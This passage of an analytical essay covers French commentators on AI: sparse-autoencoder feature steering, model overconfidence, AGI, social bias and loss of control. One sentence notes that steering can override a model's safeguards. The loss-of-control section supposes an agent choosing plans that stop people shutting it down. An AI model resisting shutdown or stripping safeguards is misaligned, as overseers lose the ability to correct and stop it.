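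Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, are more sceptical. They also worked with Llama 3.1 8B, but used a different set of SAEs. They first confirmed that the basic method works by turning up a coffee feature, which changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But another feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When they turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

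The effect of steering strength was also unpredictable. A tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and changed it to tennis only at strength 2. Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and don't estimate how common they are, but their examples show that a sensible label and one successful demonstration are not enough to establish what a feature does.

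### What a feature shows about understanding

Ronge and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's definition of when part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept appears in the input, and changing it must change the role the concept plays in the output. The Eiffel Tower feature meets both conditions fairly well. It is most active on passages about the tower, and turning it up makes the model talk about the tower.

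There is some doubt about the first condition. In the top examples, the feature peaks on "el", the last piece of "Eiffel", so it might be responding to a spelling, as the "coff" feature does. Louapre rejected features that responded only to fragments such as "iff", but he reports no test on descriptions that omit the name. The steered answers suggest that the feature represents more than a spelling, because the model called itself a large metal structure and its business ideas at α = 8 seemed vaguely inspired by French food and culture. Anthropic has stronger evidence for its bridge feature, since Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in languages such as Russian and Greek.

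Understanding a concept takes more than representing it. Someone who understands what the Eiffel Tower is can work out that a visitor to Paris in 1850 could not have climbed it, because it opened in 1889. Making a model mention the tower doesn't test whether it can draw such conclusions. Other experiments come closer to testing this. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for addition in computer code, and when they activated it on code that did something else, the model behaved as if the code added numbers. That feature helps the model work out an answer as well as choose a topic. But this is evidence about one operation, and people who think understanding requires experience of the world would not accept any number of such features as proof.

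Louapre claims only that some features correspond to meaningful concepts, and he treats feature 21576 as one that represents the Eiffel Tower. Drawing on Anthropic's work, he presents the idea that middle layers hold abstract concepts as common wisdom. He doesn't say in the article whether Llama understands what the tower is. His position is close to the one he took on image networks in 2016, but he now has an experiment in which changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

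### What steering shows about control

Louapre says he wants a systematic way to tune and evaluate steering that others could apply to different models and concepts. He judges the method by whether the model mentions the tower and still gives a good answer. Anthropic presented Golden Gate Claude partly as a step towards safety, since the same technique can strengthen or weaken features related to deception or dangerous code, but Louapre doesn't make that argument.

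By that standard, steering is a poor way to control a model, because the right strength varies from one question to the next and a user would have to know it in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen, who are more optimistic about SAEs, describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. Researchers can use it to test a feature's label. If a feature really stands for baseball, turning it up should make the model write about baseball. Ronge and colleagues compare AI models to medicines, which regulators approve on evidence of their effects in patients even when nobody fully understands how they work. They want safety researchers to concentrate on predicting and testing what a model will do.

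The comparison with prompting may be unfair to steering in one respect. Developers train models to follow instructions, and there is no reason for a model to refuse an instruction to mention a landmark. Steering would be most valuable where instructions fail, for example when a user has found a way around them, but none of the comparisons with prompting covers that case. Templeton and colleagues found that steering could override Claude's safeguards, so it can change behaviour learned in training. But that ability is as useful for removing safeguards as for strengthening them.

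## General AI and risks: what Louapre says, beside other French communicators

Of the common worries about AI, Louapre's published experiments are most relevant to how far people can trust a model's answers. Searches turned up no statement by him on whether or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, on social bias in AI systems or on loss of control, though his many videos may contain some.

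Four other French communicators have discussed some of these questions. Cédric Villani is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010 and, as a member of parliament, led the 2018 mission that laid the foundations of France's AI strategy. Jean-Paul Delahaye writes a column in the magazine Pour la Science. Lê Nguyên Hoang, also a mathematician, runs the YouTube channel Science4All and heads Tournesol, a project in which volunteers compare videos to improve recommendations. Thibaut Giraud presents philosophy on YouTube as Monsieur Phi.

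### False and misleading output

AI output can be wrong, and it can also mislead people, for example by making a guess look like knowledge. Louapre's evidence is mainly about misplaced confidence. In the February 2026 article on Eleusis that he published with Hugging Face, he describes the models' overconfidence in strong terms and compares it with the overconfidence that psychologists have documented in people. He also thinks the skills he tested matter outside the laboratory, in tasks such as debugging code and diagnosing patients. The harm he describes is fairly modest, namely that a brilliant scientist with too much faith in weak theories will waste resources on dead ends.

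Overconfidence is probably a bigger problem when a model gives advice than when it plays Louapre's game, Eleusis. In Eleusis, a model can make up for its overconfidence by holding back its guesses, but only because it makes the decision itself. Suppose a chatbot gives a doctor ten diagnoses and reports 80% confidence in each. The doctor will expect eight to be right. If only five are, the chatbot's own hesitation to act on them wouldn't help, because the doctor makes the decision.

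Delahaye's account of how language models answer questions suggests why their mistakes can be hard to spot. He explained in Pour la Science in September 2025 that the models use statistical knowledge of many texts related to the question, and of what correct sentences look like in the user's language. Even if there are few texts on an obscure subject, the model has learned from a huge number of correct sentences, so it can write a fluent answer based on little information. A model that searches the web can find some of the missing texts, but may also find unreliable ones.

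Hoang has concentrated on a different source of falsehood, the algorithms that choose which video or post a person sees next. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) wrote in *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* that these algorithms arguably matter far more for public health than the future uses of AI that people usually discuss, such as drug discovery. Billions of people already use them every day. In *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, Hoang (2020) wrote that people watch a billion hours of YouTube per day and warned that users produce and share a large amount of misinformation there.

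His argument is persuasive because of the scale. If only one hour in a thousand went to false content, people would still watch a million hours of it every day. A recommendation algorithm can send the same false video to millions of people, whereas a chatbot's mistake reaches one user at a time. But hours watched don't measure harm. Some viewers already believe a video's claims and would have looked for it anyway, and others watch without being persuaded. To show that the algorithm is responsible for harm, researchers would have to compare people's beliefs or health under different ways of choosing videos.

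Louapre and Hoang therefore describe problems that need different remedies. A better recommendation algorithm would not stop a chatbot from overstating its confidence, and even fully correcting that overconfidence would do nothing about false videos made by people.

### AGI, and whether language models think

AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Louapre's article mentions ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, only to contrast it with Eleusis. He says cautiously, without making a forecast, that we can learn "something" from his own results about whether models are ready for open-ended reasoning in the real world.

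Delahaye came closer to the question in an older column, published in Pour la Science in January 2024. He listed what chatbots could do, from translating texts and writing administrative letters to composing poems and explaining jokes, and asked whether people had finally managed to put a broad intelligence into machines. The best reason to take the idea seriously is that one program does all these things, whereas a chess program only plays chess. But a system can attempt many kinds of tasks and still be unreliable at many of them, so a long list isn't enough to show that chatbots have a broad intelligence.

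His 2025 description of models as users of statistical knowledge may sound more dismissive, but it describes a mechanism without setting a clear limit on what it can achieve. In Eleusis, the models did better on familiar rules, which fits Delahaye's description, but they also had to combine new evidence. The AI proofs of 2026 are a stronger example, because no existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If statistical knowledge of texts is enough to produce one, we can conclude little from the phrase about what a model can't do.

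Giraud's book *La Parole aux machines* (2025) opens with the claim that "we have lost the monopoly on language", according to a review in La Vie des idées (2026). The 480-page book is a philosophical introduction to large language models that covers how they work and whether they understand. The opening claim is hard to dispute as a description of what machines now produce. One consequence is that fluent text is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it. Someone could still object that producing sentences is different from using language, because a speaker normally means something and wants to be understood. The claim therefore leaves open whether the models understand.

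After ChatGPT's release, Villani wrote in a column for the magazine of the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, that an intelligent being thinks, draws on its experience and sensations to analyse a problem, and actively looks for a way through. In his view, ChatGPT does none of this. It is a sophisticated mathematical formula that uses statistical tools and a body of texts to produce its answers.

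Villani repeated the point in July 2026 in Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, a debate with Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, a mathematician of another generation who also works on AI. A program doesn't think, Villani said, because it doesn't want, seek or desire anything. It remains "nothing but a formula". Pillaud-Vivien is more relaxed about this vocabulary and says that "AI" has come to mean an intelligence that reasons through language.

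Villani's argument is weakest where it relies on the word "formula". Neuroscientists use equations to describe how neurons fire, and if they could describe a person's whole brain this way, that person would still think. So carrying out a formula isn't enough to show that a program doesn't think. His point about wants and experience is more convincing, because people have these and language models may lack them.

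Even so, it isn't obvious that a model seeks nothing. In one example from Louapre's article, the line of accepted cards starts with the four of spades, and the model plays the four of clubs, explaining that it wants to test whether the secret rule depends on rank. The model is seeking the rule if seeking means choosing actions that are likely to answer a question, but nobody could establish from a card game whether it also feels a desire to find the rule. Louapre avoids the problem by judging metacognition from what a model does. He and Villani could accept the same results and still disagree about whether models "think".

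### Whether Villani has changed his mind

Villani described what language models are in nearly the same way in the column and in July 2026, although the models improved enormously in between. But he now seems more worried about what AI will do to people, especially mathematicians.

In his earlier statements, Louapre gave AI a fairly modest role. The headline of his column was that AI would help people repair the planet if they really wanted to. In 2024, according to a profile by the news site ActuIA, he called AI a fascinating subject but not a solution to every global problem, and said that inequality and the ecological crisis were more pressing. The profile is a second-hand summary, so it is weak evidence of his exact emphasis.

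By the July debate he was warning that AI could take away the pleasure of understanding. He said that discovering an idea is a deep human joy as well as productive work, and that a civilisation that automated even the pleasure of thinking would be a strange one. The sharpest statement came on 1 November 2026, when *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani* (Dufeigneux, 2026) reported that Villani had warned of the "replacement" of mathematicians by AI and admitted that the scientific world had been somewhat naive. The article appeared less than four weeks after OpenAI released mathematical results in October.

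In July, Villani defined AI as any electronic technique that automates a task "one would have thought reserved for humans" and that attracts buzz. He had used the part about automation since his work on the 2018 report, and he calls it a pseudo-definition because it depends on who "one" is and what that person would have thought. By this definition, a machine has to do the task but doesn't have to think, so it is consistent to say that a formula which can't think may replace people who can.

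The word "replacement" may still go too far. Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and explain why an answer is true, and the enormous computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves much to explain. This is a good reply for now, but it depends on AI remaining worse at these tasks than it has become at proving theorems.

### Bias

Social bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how an AI system treats groups of people, such as women and men. In the Eleusis article, Louapre mostly uses "bias" to mean confirmation bias. His results can't be extended to social bias because the game involves no groups of people.

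His method of measuring calibration could be useful here, but only if researchers applied it to each group separately. Suppose a medical model's confidence is 80% for each of 200 patients, 100 from each of two groups. It is right about 90 patients in the first group and 70 in the second, or 80% overall, so it looks well calibrated. But it is overconfident about the second group, and those patients would suffer most of the harm.

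Villani addressed social bias in his 2018 policy report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, which proposed "discrimination impact assessments" to encourage designers to consider the social consequences of their algorithms. These assessments would look for harm early, while a system is still easy to change, but designers would tend to check only the groups and uses they had already thought of. The proposal also predates ChatGPT, and a general-purpose chatbot has far more possible uses than the specialised systems of 2018. Searches found no statement on social bias from 2025 or 2026 by any of the four.

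### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Villani's remark that a program wants nothing doesn't rule this out, and he may not think it does. A chess program has no desire to win and still beats nearly everyone. Likewise, if an AI agent has the task of keeping a website online for a week, a plan that prevents people from shutting the agent down may score better than one that allows it, because a shutdown could take the website offline. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems choose such plans.

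Pillaud-Vivien describes a slower danger. In the July debate he expected "agentic" AI, which can launch tasks, change files and operate software, to be the next kind to reach the general public. He thinks diffuse changes may be more important politically: people's cognitive dependence on AI, the concentration of power, and the gradual delegation of basic intellectual functions. A company might be free to switch off its AI agents but unable to manage without them, because nobody on the staff understands the code the agents have written. Dependence on AI differs from dependence on electricity, which people still control, when they also hand over the judgement they would need to notice that something has gone wrong.

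Villani also discusses competition in Off Investigation's *L’IA, champ de bataille entre la Chine et les Etats-Unis* (2026), where he says that China and the United States have put phenomenal resources into AI. According to him, Chinese companies have to raise productivity by 30% with AI, and Silicon Valley has adopted an "inhuman" working pattern of nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week (72 hours). He also suggested in July that some of the gains could cancel out. If everyone has the same tools, everyone may spend more just to keep their place, for example when AI improves both cyberattacks and the defences against them. This race could also weaken control, because a developer that pauses to fix a fault risks falling behind.

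The main question about control of recommendation algorithms is who has it. A company can change its algorithm whenever it likes, so people have not lost control in the strict sense, but the public may be unable to make the company change it. In *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, Hoang describes two attempts to make companies do so. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission took action against TikTok under the Digital Services Act for failing to regulate the app's addictive design. At around the same time, a lawsuit in California accused Meta and YouTube of having "engineered addiction", partly through recommendation AI. According to the lawsuit, this went beyond hosting content. A company that selects what each person sees has a larger part in the result than one that only stores what users upload.

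Hoang emphasises systems already in use, which has the advantage that people can observe the harm and test remedies. But dangers from more capable AI aren't necessarily smaller just because they haven't happened yet. The two concerns also overlap. An algorithm that maximises viewing time when people would prefer to be well informed has the wrong goal, and developers of more capable systems face the same difficulty in specifying the right one.

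### What kind of evidence could change these views

The five communicators rely on different kinds of evidence, so new findings would affect their positions differently. Louapre's claims are the easiest to overturn because anyone with access to newer models could run the Eleusis games again. If those models stated their confidence accurately and guessed at the right time, his finding would no longer describe current AI. His results are precise, but they cover a narrow subject.

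Delahaye mostly explains other people's work to general readers, so he can cover more ground, and his account should change as the research does. Hoang combines research with public advocacy and a working project. A platform could in principle test his claim about recommendation algorithms by giving randomly chosen users a different algorithm and comparing users' beliefs a few months later. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation to do this, so the companies under criticism control much of the best evidence.

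Better performance alone would not refute Villani's claim that programs don't think. He could watch a model prove any theorem and still call the model a formula, so his position on this point could stay the same through 2026. His worry about replacement, by contrast, depends on what the models can do and on how many mathematicians universities continue to employ. Giraud's question about understanding is only partly empirical. Experiments like Louapre's can show what a model does with a concept, but philosophers still have to argue about how much of that counts as understanding.
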